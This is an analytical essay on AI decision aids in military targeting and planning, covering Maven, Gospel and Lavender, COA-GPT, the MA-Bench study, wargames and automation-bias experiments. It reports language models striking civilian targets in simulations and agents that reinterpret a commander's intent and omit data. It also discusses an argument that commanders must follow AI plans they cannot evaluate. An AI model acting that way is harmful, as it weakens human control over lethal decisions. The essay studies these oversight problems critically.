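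The numbers are at least consistent with each other. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed as authentic, Stanley wrote that US forces used more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. If those were the first 96 hours, US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and about 333 a day over the next three, which is close to the average of 324 a day for the remaining 11,000 targets over 34 days. The first day's total was roughly three times the later daily average. But all these counts seem to originate with the US military, and none separates the targets that Maven proposed from those that people had already listed.

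Claims about how much the software contributed are weaker. The declaration, as The Debrief published it, credits the efficiency of those 96 hours to a version of xAI's Grok model. CSIS says Anthropic supplied Maven's language models up to that time. CSIS also calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Yet Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, put the effort at nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. His comparison is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain in the number of targets US forces can hit in a day, though there may have been such a gain in the number each analyst can process.

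### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military used two AI decision aids in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. The journalist Yuval Abraham based the report on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

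According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the early part of the war. The army had checked a sample by hand and found the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. After that, officers could treat its output almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the person was a man. The officers also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant.

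If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking everyone would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. A reviewer who checks only whether the person is a man can catch women marked by mistake, but not wrongly marked men.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. Its stated policy required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the definitions in international law and the army's own directives. It also said it assessed expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

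The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. In both, software combines intelligence about people, an analyst receives its output, and a human approves the attack. They differ on what the analyst did with that output. The officers were anonymous and described their own experience, which may not hold for every unit. The military described its rules, which do not show how long anyone looked at a file. Time-stamped records of individual reviews could settle much of the disagreement.

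The military was more open about Gospel. In November 2023 it described the system on its website as a way to produce targets quickly, and said the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification. Like the commander's approval of all 200 recommendations, a perfect match could mean either that the program had become as good as the analysts or that the analysts had stopped disagreeing with it.

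A former chief of staff of the Israeli military said that one of its systems could produce about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously, Tech Brew reported. That is about 730 times as many, and the number of people able to check targets is very unlikely to have grown nearly as much. Assaad and Dorsey think that Gospel and Lavender could both pass a formal legal review, but that the way the army used them is a problem, especially the volume of targets.

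### Seeing what the system shows

David Deptula, a retired US general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, says the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. That distinction identifies who gives approval, but a program can influence the approval long before anyone gives it. In September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses had told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

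A commander can remove a target from a recommended list but cannot correct an omission without knowing about it. If the program puts a yellow box around a warehouse and nothing around the clinic beside it, the commander sees one object of interest. If it lists the warehouse but misses a real ammunition store two streets away, the commander never learns that there was a better choice. The 2018 doctrine warns commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective. This warning is sometimes correct, but it also gives anyone with doubts about a single building a reason to keep quiet.

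Human staffs filter information too, but the intelligence officer, the artillery officer and the lawyer may have different sources, and one may contradict another in front of the commander. Palantir advertises that Maven's users share one synchronised view of the battlefield. This prevents a good deal of confusion, but when the view is wrong, everyone in the room may make the same mistake.

AI that acts without being asked would add to the strain. If a program sends a drone to film the warehouse, opens a folder and fills it, the staff will have a well-documented target before anyone has asked whether the warehouse was worth looking at.

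### Judgements inside a score

The weights in the brigade's comparison of the ford and the bridge were written down, but target scores can contain judgements that are much harder to find. Suppose a program scores 10,000 buildings, of which 300 are ammunition stores, and marks every building above a certain score.

| Setting | Buildings marked | Real ammunition stores | Wrong buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
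| Strict | 220 | 200 | 20 |
| Loose | 560 | 280 | 280 |

The loose setting finds 80 more ammunition stores than the strict one, but it also adds 260 wrong buildings. That may be fine if analysts check every building, and appalling if the list goes straight to the guns. The person who chose the setting may have been an engineer who didn't know how the list would be used. One officer described the same problem with Lavender to +972, saying that the number of people it classed as militants depended on where the army set the threshold.

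Ranking works similarly. A list ordered by strategic importance puts a missile depot ahead of a fuel truck. Unless somebody has built civilian risk into the ranking, it can also put a depot under a block of flats ahead of one in the desert. A planner who works down the list accepts that order without discussing it.

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) is most concerned about numbers being used in place of legal judgement. Armies did this before AI, for example with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a limit on expected civilian deaths that some armies use in approving strikes. Proportionality also depends on the military advantage, so five expected deaths might be lawful in an attack on a launcher about to fire at a city but unlawful in an attack on an empty lorry. A fixed limit of ten would allow both. Dorsey argues that decision aids make the problem worse because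 they produce such numbers faster and for far more targets. The US rule against deciding on numbers alone addresses this danger, but it only works if the commander has time to weigh other factors.

### How long a review takes

One person who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have 86.4 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 167 person-hours, which would require seven people working round the clock or 21 people each working an eight-hour shift.

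Many of the targets on the first day of the war with Iran must have been ready beforehand, so these sums do not describe what happened that day. Under the 2018 doctrine, each regional command keeps a database of targets for its war plans and updates it in peacetime. If Central Command's staff had spent ten minutes on each target and spread the work over the 30 days before the war, it would have taken them less than six hours a day. Preparing a proper folder takes far longer than ten minutes, but the staff had years to do it.

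Preparing targets in advance creates a different problem, because a building can change after the staff has finished assessing it. Under the doctrine, units therefore confirm during phase five that planned targets are still valid and correctly located. For a prepared target, the useful figure is the time between the last careful examination and the attack.

The stock of prepared targets also runs down. At 324 targets a day, the later pace in Iran, a single approver would have about four and a half minutes for each, and ten-minute reviews would take 54 person-hours a day. A large headquarters can easily find that many hours, so careful review is possible at these rates, but the commander has to set people aside for it.

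Armies may be tempted to do the reverse, because one of Maven's selling points is that it needs fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Tech Brew applies the figure of 20 to the war with Iran, but CSIS traces it to the exercises. Twenty people working eight-hour shifts supply 160 person-hours a day. Ten-minute reviews of 1,000 targets would take about 167, so 20 people could not quite finish them in a day even if they did nothing else. With 2,000 people, 16 person-hours would be available for each target.

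Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that the programme can now handle 5,000 targets in a day. A lone approver would have about 17 seconds for each, and ten-minute reviews would occupy 35 people round the clock. At that pace, even a well-stocked database would soon run out of targets, and most reviews would have to happen during the war.

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes scale and pace as the new elements in the Iran campaign. Speed has a military purpose, since a missile launcher may move within the hour, but a warehouse or headquarters will usually still be there tomorrow. A commander could therefore require slow reviews for fixed targets and allow fast ones only for targets that can escape, with little military disadvantage in most campaigns.

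### Old errors in new formats

A program that combines 179 sources will reproduce their mistakes. If an agency's database still lists a building as part of a military base, the program can add recent satellite images, exact coordinates and a recommended bomb to the outdated entry. The entry then looks like a new analysis, although nobody has rechecked what the building is used for. Something like this seems to have preceded the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran.

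Precise coordinates are especially misleading because they show where the bomb will land but not who is inside the target. Kane and Chaudhry worry that people will defer to language models because the models present recommendations in fluent prose, with coordinates and priorities. A junior analyst who wrote "probably an ammunition store, according to a 2015 report" would at least have shown the commander the weakness in the evidence.

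Combining sources can also create false agreement. Suppose three sources are each wrong about a building one time in ten. If they are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in a thousand cases. But if they all copied the same database entry, they will be wrong together one time in ten, and the screen will show three matching sources either way. A commander who wants a second source needs to know where each one got its information.

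This danger existed before the software. In 2016, Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* cited a Defense Department manual warning that careless target development could, in extreme cases, damage the strategic position of the United States and its allies. Analysts at that time could make the same mistake about an old entry, but they could not repeat it across hundreds of folders in an afternoon, as the software can.

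### What the tools do well

Before Maven, much of what the sensors collected went unused. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Software can search all the images, and a wider search may find an ammunition store far from any houses.

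Programs also apply a check in the same way every time. A tired officer may forget to compare the 300th target with the no-strike list, whereas a program will compare all of them and can do it again an hour before the attack. It could also search recent images for signs of a school or clinic, such as a playground or parked ambulances, and flag prepared targets whose surroundings have changed. Nadibaidze and colleagues include humanitarian benefits among the opportunities they review, and Dorsey, who mostly writes about the risks, accepts that decision aids can in some cases help to prevent violations of the law. Consistency only helps if the check is good, because a program that doesn't recognise clinics in converted houses will miss all of them.

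CSIS goes further and concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgement. Its main evidence is the exercise with 20 people, which measured how well the cell performed in time-critical targeting but did not show how often a careful reviewer would have rejected the cell's targets.

The best argument for the tools is that they could free time for judgement. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software halved the gathering, an analyst would gain 48.5 hours in every 100, about 16 times the time previously spent on analysis. A headquarters can use those hours to ask what each building is used for and who is inside, to produce more targets, or to cut staff. The commander makes that choice by setting the number of targets and the size of the staff.

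## Recommendations in operational planning

A targeting staff may present a commander with hundreds of buildings a day. The brigade commander at the river makes only a few planning decisions in an evening, but each commits thousands of soldiers. Planning usually allows more time for each decision than targeting does, but it is much harder to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

Someone could eventually check whether the grain warehouse held ammunition, but no such check can settle whether the brigade should have used the ford or the bridge. Luck can make a good plan fail or a poor one succeed. The possible plans are also countless, since each can vary in its route, timing and reserve. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, points out that once a commander adopts one plan, nobody can find out how another would have gone. A plan's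 effects may also appear late. One that uses up the brigade's bridging equipment tonight may cause no trouble until the brigade reaches the next river a week later.

### A river crossing with an AI planner

Suppose the brigade again receives its order to seize the road junction by morning, but now has a planning program built on a language model. The commander dictates an intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended result. In this case, it is to take the junction by dawn with enough strength left to hold it. A planner loads the intent into the program with division's order, the intelligence reports, a map and a list of units. The commander then looks at three courses of action, picks one, and receives a draft order.

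| Stage | What the commander sees | What the software has settled unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the intent | The commander's own words | "Enough strength" means 80 per cent of the tanks |
| Mission analysis | A two-page summary of division's order | The summary omits a request, in an annex, to keep the town's waterworks running |
| Assumptions | "River fordable in the north" | The river will stay at this afternoon's depth |
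| Developing courses of action | Three plans | The program generated 40 plans and dropped 37, including all those that reached the junction after dawn |
| War-gaming | Expected losses for each plan | The enemy reserve will not move until the brigade starts to cross |
| Comparison | A ranked list | Losing one tank is as bad as arriving half an hour late |
| Draft order | Twelve pages of text | The battalion that has had the least rest crosses first |

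Any of these choices might be right. But a commander who saw only plans to arrive by dawn had no reason to ask division for a two-hour delay, and division might have agreed to it.

Human staffs also make choices they don't report, but several people usually share the work, and the commander can ask them what they left out. When one program does all the work, anything it omits from the summary is also missing from all three plans, so comparing the plans will not reveal the omission. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* similarly warns that poorly integrated tools can narrow how a headquarters interprets a situation and reduce the options it considers.

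The example combines tasks that most published systems handle separately. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes AI support for the entire planning cycle as largely unexplored in research. The US Defense Department is trying to build something close to such full-cycle support. According to Drinkall, the department wants its Thunderforge prototype to draft plans and orders and to war-game courses of action automatically, starting with its commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

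### Omissions in mission analysis

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, in which the staff works out what the task is. For each of ten invented crises, the models received ten to twelve documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of the requirements and failed an average of about 48 per crisis.

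In one scenario, the United States enforces a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians while planners prepare for regime change in case the president orders it. The experts wanted the brief to state that the two efforts had to be kept separate, because mixing them would make the protective mission look like the start of an invasion. The models did worst on judgements of this kind, meeting 33 per cent of the requirements when they had to infer the answer, compared with 58 per cent when a single document stated it.

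A keyword search of the grader's reasons classed about 60 per cent of the missed requirements as outright omissions and under 2 per cent as wrong or unsupported statements, and left 28 per cent unclassified. A commander reading such a brief would find few false statements to question. The models were especially weak at listing the information a commander would need before deciding (31 per cent) and the points at which the commander would have to decide (38 per cent). Those parts of a brief should show the commander which choices are coming.

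An easier failure to spot was that a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence in every brief on one crisis and in four out of five on another, with no explanation.

The study comes from Scale AI, which sells planning software. It includes no briefs by human staffs for comparison, and a human staff might miss just as much. Planning work is also hard to score. Four experienced planners graded a sample, and their agreement was only moderate (0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), even though they just had to judge whether a brief met a written requirement.

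### COA-GPT

COA-GPT is a US Army research program that uses a language model to generate courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) described an early version. The user entered the mission, a description of the terrain, the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit and, optionally, a map image. The program also gave the model short extracts from doctrine. Within seconds, the model produced several plans, each with a name, a summary and one command for every friendly unit. The user then picked a plan and asked for changes in ordinary language.

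The model's instructions required it to explain in each summary why the plan was feasible and why its risks were acceptable. The commander normally decides whether a risk is acceptable. Here the commander read the model's answer along with the plan.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the program in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. They generated five plans with each version of the program and ran each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert on average and beat the older AI methods. However, COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the human or the other programs did. The researchers suggest this was because COA-GPT gave each unit a single command at the start, while the others could keep steering their units.

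The designers' scoring valued friendly and enemy units equally and did not count civilians. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or driven back across. Suppose one plan gets 12 units across, destroys 10 enemy units and loses 8 of its own, for a score of 120 + 100 − 80 = 140. A more cautious plan gets 10 across, destroys 6 and loses 2, for 100 + 60 − 20 = 140. The scores are equal, although the first plan loses six more friendly units. The researchers reported casualties separately, but a commander who saw only the total would not know how the designers had weighted friendly and enemy losses.

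The enemy in the game mostly held fixed positions or flew a set patrol. The "human feedback" was the same two instructions each time, the first of which sent both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The test therefore showed that the program could follow a correction, but it did not measure whether a commander could tell which plans needed correcting.

In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders at several levels could now direct the program by drawing on a shared map. The Army hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Its statement came out during the exercise and gave no results, including on plan quality, expected casualties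 or the errors that soldiers caught. The researchers deferred the question of how the program changes the responsibilities of planning staffs.

Speed was a priority elsewhere in the exercise too. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, said that the trial of another system, Next Generation Command and Control, was testing "decision speed at the operational level, at scale". The Army can easily measure speed in a two-week exercise, but to find out whether the plans are better, it would have to run many of them against opponents who think and adapt.

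### Wargames with AI-assisted staffs

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports on two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. The players used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In a game about the Pacific, the organisers discouraged one team from using Donovan, a generative AI tool, at the start because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players noticed this only after about thirty minutes of play. Even then, one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. The flaw was not surprising, since *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes Donovan as weak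 at computation and at reasoning about geography.

In the other exercise, trainee Army strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students left it out of their proposals, and Donovan did not prompt them to consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf go too far in concluding that generative AI cannot reason its way to something for which it has no precedent, since the students missed Taiwan too. In *MA-Bench*, newer models got a third of the inferred judgements right, so they are weak at this kind of inference but sometimes succeed. The students also ended with a far less aggressive policy than Donovan had first recommended, so they had not simply adopted its advice.

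Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They give no figures on how quickly a team without Donovan would have found a similar flaw, and results from other exercises are mixed. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that AI helped novice planners at the Army's staff college get through more work and apply doctrine more deeply in a November 2025 wargame. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, cite a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders questioned the AI's reasoning so much that their decisions slowed. Even Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in such exercises, concedes that they have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine.

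### Language models in a simulated war

Drinkall's 90 simulated crises also show how a model's choices can change as a conflict goes on. In each simulation, a single model ran all six fictional states for 14 turns. Each state could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, divided equally among military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals, and dual-use targets such as bridges. Each of the three models ran 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

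LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. Dividing each model's average number of civilian strikes by its share gives roughly five strikes per simulation that had any, for all three models. The models therefore differed mainly in how often they struck civilian targets at all. A headquarters that tried Gemini-2.5 in only one simulation would probably have seen no civilian strikes, and might have concluded that the model never made them.

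Drinkall also used data from past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A headquarters revises its plans many times during an operation, so a check on the first plan may not reveal how the program will behave a week later. However, the long list of strikes may have encouraged aggression, and without human players for comparison, the study cannot show whether people would also have become harsher as the war went on.

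### Plans that commanders cannot assess

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game broke with normal practice and shocked expert commentators. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move. Later commentators regarded it as the move that won the game.

Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects to see it in military planning. A program might recommend sending a tank into a town where an army would normally send infantry. Its data may suggest that the streets are almost empty of enemy infantry and that the tank can reach the enemy's positions by a bridge before they are ready. The commander may see only a tank going into narrow streets, where tanks are easy to destroy. Simpson argues roughly as follows:

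1. Much of the advantage of AI planning will come from plans that a human commander would not have chosen.
2. A commander cannot judge such a plan by accepted principles, because it goes against them. The only guide is the program's general reliability.
3. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the people who test and authorise the program.
4. A commander who uses the program as instructed is therefore not to blame if the plan goes wrong. Responsibility moves to the institutions that approved it.
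5. If the army knows that the program's plan will achieve the objective better and with less risk to troops and civilians, the commander has a duty to follow it.

Simpson applies the fourth step to ordinary recommendations as well, and thinks that commanders would lose their claim to praise along with the blame.

Commanders have always relied on expertise they lacked, which seems to support following a program's plan on trust. Hill and Blair give the example of General William Sherman, who in 1863 thought Ulysses Grant's plan to march on Vicksburg without a supply line was reckless. He carried it out anyway, and it worked. But Sherman was a subordinate following an order. Grant had made the decision, understood it and could answer for it, and nobody is in that position when a commander follows a program's plan on trust.

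The brigade's engineer is a closer comparison, but the engineer only tells the commander whether the bridge will hold, and the commander weighs that answer against everything else. When a program supplies the whole plan, the plan already includes that weighing. AlphaGo's designers chose to have it maximise its chance of winning and ignore the margin. Simpson accepts that the same choice would matter far more in real life. A commander can fully trust a forecast that the tank will probably reach the bridge and still reject the plan because fighting in the town would kill too many civilians.

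The fifth step also depends on the army knowing that the plan is better. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned from 4.9 million games against itself, with fixed rules and a clear winner each time. No army has a comparable record of wars. Simpson considers whether commanders could learn from training when to trust a program, and replies that real enemies behave differently and keep adapting. This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for a duty to comply, because if success in training is a poor guide to success in war, an army will seldom know that a surprising plan is better. The duty makes most sense for repetitive tasks such as routing supply convoys, where the army can build a record of the program's results during the operation.

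Simpson also compares soldiers with patients. A patient may refuse a treatment recommended by an AI because nobody can explain the recommendation. Soldiers must obey, so Simpson argues that their commander should not give up better results for the sake of an explanation. This argument is convincing if the better results are certain. Otherwise, because soldiers cannot refuse, they have a strong claim to have their lives risked only when someone with authority has a reason for it.

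A commander can often find such a reason without understanding the program. If sending in the tank makes sense only when the streets are nearly empty, the commander can send a drone to check. Hill and Blair warn that a program may make up a plausible explanation afterwards, but the truth of a claim about enemy infantry doesn't depend on what produced it. They propose having several independently developed programs work on the same problem, with a person stepping in when the results disagree. That could catch many errors, though it could also hold back a brilliant plan that only one program had found.

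### Agents that interpret the commander's intent

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, is concerned with agents. An agent of this kind uses a language model to break a goal into steps, carries them out with other tools, checks the results and continues until it reaches the goal. Given the instruction to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it could direct sensors, plan interceptions and change its priorities when a new aircraft appeared on radar. Davidovic writes mainly about agents that combine sensor data and manage battles, but planning depends on much of the same data. The argument has four steps:

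1. Human judgement has to form part of the explanation of why an attack happened. It is not enough that a person gave the final approval.
2. The main explanations of an attack are the intentions behind the operation and the data used to choose the target and the means of attack.
3. An agent interprets those intentions by turning them into smaller goals. It also takes the initiative in collecting data, discarding some of it and deciding when to consult a person.
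4. A person who approves the result therefore contributes too little judgement, even with the power to refuse.

Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer withheld a video that proved an alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. Omissions were the models' most common failure in *MA-Bench*, which makes this worry more plausible.

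Commanders have long let other people take the initiative and interpret their intent. Many Western armies teach this as mission command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* explains that the commander sets the intent, and subordinates decide and act as independently as possible. Most generals since Napoleon have relied on others in this way and still exercised command. This is the best reply to the objection that AI recommendations leave the commander with too little judgement.

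Davidovic could answer that subordinates are human, so human judgement still explains the result, even if it is not the commander's. That is a fair answer, and delegation depends on subordinates who can be held responsible. The article on mission command quotes John Boyd, an American air force strategist, who described the German approach as a "contract" in which the subordinate serves the superior's intent and is free to choose the method. A subordinate who breaks the contract can lose the job, and a police officer who hides a video can face discipline. An AI agent faces neither penalty, so an army that uses one has to make a person responsible for how the agent interprets the intent and for what it leaves out.

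To do this, that person needs ways to limit the agent. In *UNTYING THE OODA LOOP*, White (2026) wants commanders to exercise their judgement before the fighting starts, by setting confidence thresholds, testing the software hard and building in automatic circuit-breakers. Davidovic doubts that judgement exercised so early can explain what an agent does after it has revised its goals several times. The agent may also have to interpret the rule on when to ask for help. But Davidovic also recommends control software with some parts that no language model interprets, which would allow fixed stops.

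At the river, the brigade could make the program stop and list its assumptions before it generated any plans, and stop again before it discarded any. A headquarters planning overnight has time for both stops, but one fighting off a drone attack may not have time for either. The argument is therefore weaker against planning agents than against agents that manage a fast battle. It still applies to choices that nobody thought to reserve for humans. For example, a list of assumptions about the river and the enemy might not include the program's use of "enough strength" to mean 80 per cent of the tanks.

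## When approval counts as a decision

A common reply to worries about AI recommendations is that a human approved the result, so a human decided. Annett and Giordano, writing for the US National Defense University, describe the simplest military AI systems as analytic tools that detect patterns and generate recommendations. They hold that people remain the decision-makers at that level and that their judgement is "active, visible, and attributable".

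A brigade commander who approves the shelling of a grain warehouse after a two-second glance has still made a decision, because the approval commits the force and the commander answers for it. The signature shows whose judgement it was, but not whether the commander thought about the warehouse at all.

### Nominal and informed approval

An approval is informed if the approver knew what the recommendation was based on and how it might be wrong, had time to check it, and could have refused it. If any of these conditions is missing, the approval is nominal. It has the same legal force, but it adds little or no human judgement to the recommendation.

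| | Nominal approval of the attack on the warehouse | Informed approval of the same attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver knew | The program gave the building a score of 92 | The program often confuses grain stores with ammunition stores, and a patrol saw soldiers unloading shells there this morning |
| Time to check | Twenty seconds, with forty more marks waiting | Long enough to send up a drone or call the patrol |
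| Power to refuse | Division demands a written explanation for every rejected mark and none for an approved one | Rejecting a mark takes no more paperwork than approving it |

ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, published a letter asking Congress to set a similar minimum. Under its proposal, a human operator would have to approve every target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", and could not just rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. But time and information are not sufficient if an officer can lose the job for refusing a target.

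Commanders don't have to do the checking themselves. If an analyst called the patrol and told the commander what it had seen, the commander's approval can be informed. The arrangement fails when the analyst expects the commander to check the mark and the commander assumes the analyst already has, so the file shows two approvals of a mark that nobody checked.

A commander may also approve a rule instead of a target. For example, the rule may let the guns fire at any rocket launcher that the program marks and an analyst confirms on live video. Approving such a rule is delegation, like deciding to follow the staff's advice all year, so the analysts' approvals are the ones that need to be informed.

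### Checking an output without seeing the reasoning

An officer who cannot find out why a program gave a warehouse a high score can still verify the target, as the law requires, by finding evidence about the building that did not come from the program.

A bipartisan bill in Congress would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after it became law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence systems would be exempt, presumably because their crews may have only seconds to fire.

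The term "non-AI source" is the weak point, because an officer could meet the requirement by looking up the same old database entry that the program used. A system like Maven already combines so many sources that a headquarters wanting an independent check may have to collect new information, such as video from another drone flight.

A good track record cannot replace that check. If 95 of 100 similar marks were right, the commander has a reason to take this one seriously, but still does not know whether it is right about this warehouse.

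#### Errors made before the reviewer arrives

Legal writers on decision aids have mostly examined the human operator's available time, knowledge and possible biases. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify applies to every stage of the process. Wolf uses +972's account of Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that the account is accurate.

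The process begins when somebody decides which class of people the army may lawfully attack, such as the operatives of a particular armed group. Somebody then chooses how to sort people into that class. Soldiers who meet them could do it, or analysts who read their files, or software. If software does it, somebody also selects the features that count as signs of membership before the program classifies individuals. Finally, the army has to locate each person. In the +972 account, a second program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted operators when a marked man reached his home.

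The designers might treat frequent changes of phone number as a sign of membership, even though many aid workers also change numbers often. An analyst who reviews one file may see nothing wrong, because the file does show frequent changes. Testing that feature on people whose occupations the army already knows could expose the mistake before the program marks anyone. Another error could occur later, if the program classifies a man correctly but the operators follow his phone while his brother is carrying it. Catching that error requires a different check, shortly before the attack.

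Wolf still considers human oversight essential. But if much of the verification takes place weeks earlier in a testing office, the commander can give informed approval only after learning what the testers did and didn't check.

### The West Point experiment

Even an officer with time and information may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, and until recently there was very little experimental evidence on it from soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 test of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 invited, and compares them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who did the same task in 2022. The members of the public had all attended university and were 25 or younger.

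Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had to say whether each belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with ten or seven seconds for each picture and some of the features obscured.

In each round, participants answered first. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. To measure automation bias, they used only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye.

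| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept the first answer after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

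The third row is the most useful for judging an approver, because the second also includes rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could have made the mistake of following wrong advice. Cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and the public nearly one time in five. The margin of error for the cadets is wide, from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

Why the cadets did better is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped. But in their statistical analysis, AI background did not predict the mistake, and neither did trust in AI, practice score, age or sex. Something else about the cadets must account for the difference, such as their military training, how the academy selects students, or greater effort on a task that resembled their future job.

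Cadets also paid attention to what they were told about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was not. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference to them. The public changed their answers about equally often whatever they heard about testing. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign that their trust was well calibrated. The response was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. An army that overstates how well it has tested a program could therefore mislead the officers who pay attention to testing.

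Conditions in the experiment favoured human judgement more than those in many headquarters do. Participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst usually sees the yellow box and the building together. The automation-bias figures also come only from rounds in which people could see every feature they needed. In some of the harder rounds a feature was completely hidden, which is closer to what a commander faces when judging what is under a warehouse roof. The stakes and workload were also lower, since a cadet's mistake could not kill anyone and participants did not have forty more marks to answer that morning.

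An army could copy the helpful part of the design by having analysts record what they think a building is before the program shows its mark, at least for a sample of targets. Their disagreements with the program would also show how often each was wrong.

#### Earlier experiments

Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits and control rooms. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people did a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations even when valid instruments contradicted them (errors of commission). People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

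The West Point experiment measured only errors of commission. The cadets' results therefore don't show how often officers would make errors of omission in targeting, such as overlooking the clinic beside the warehouse because the program had not marked it.

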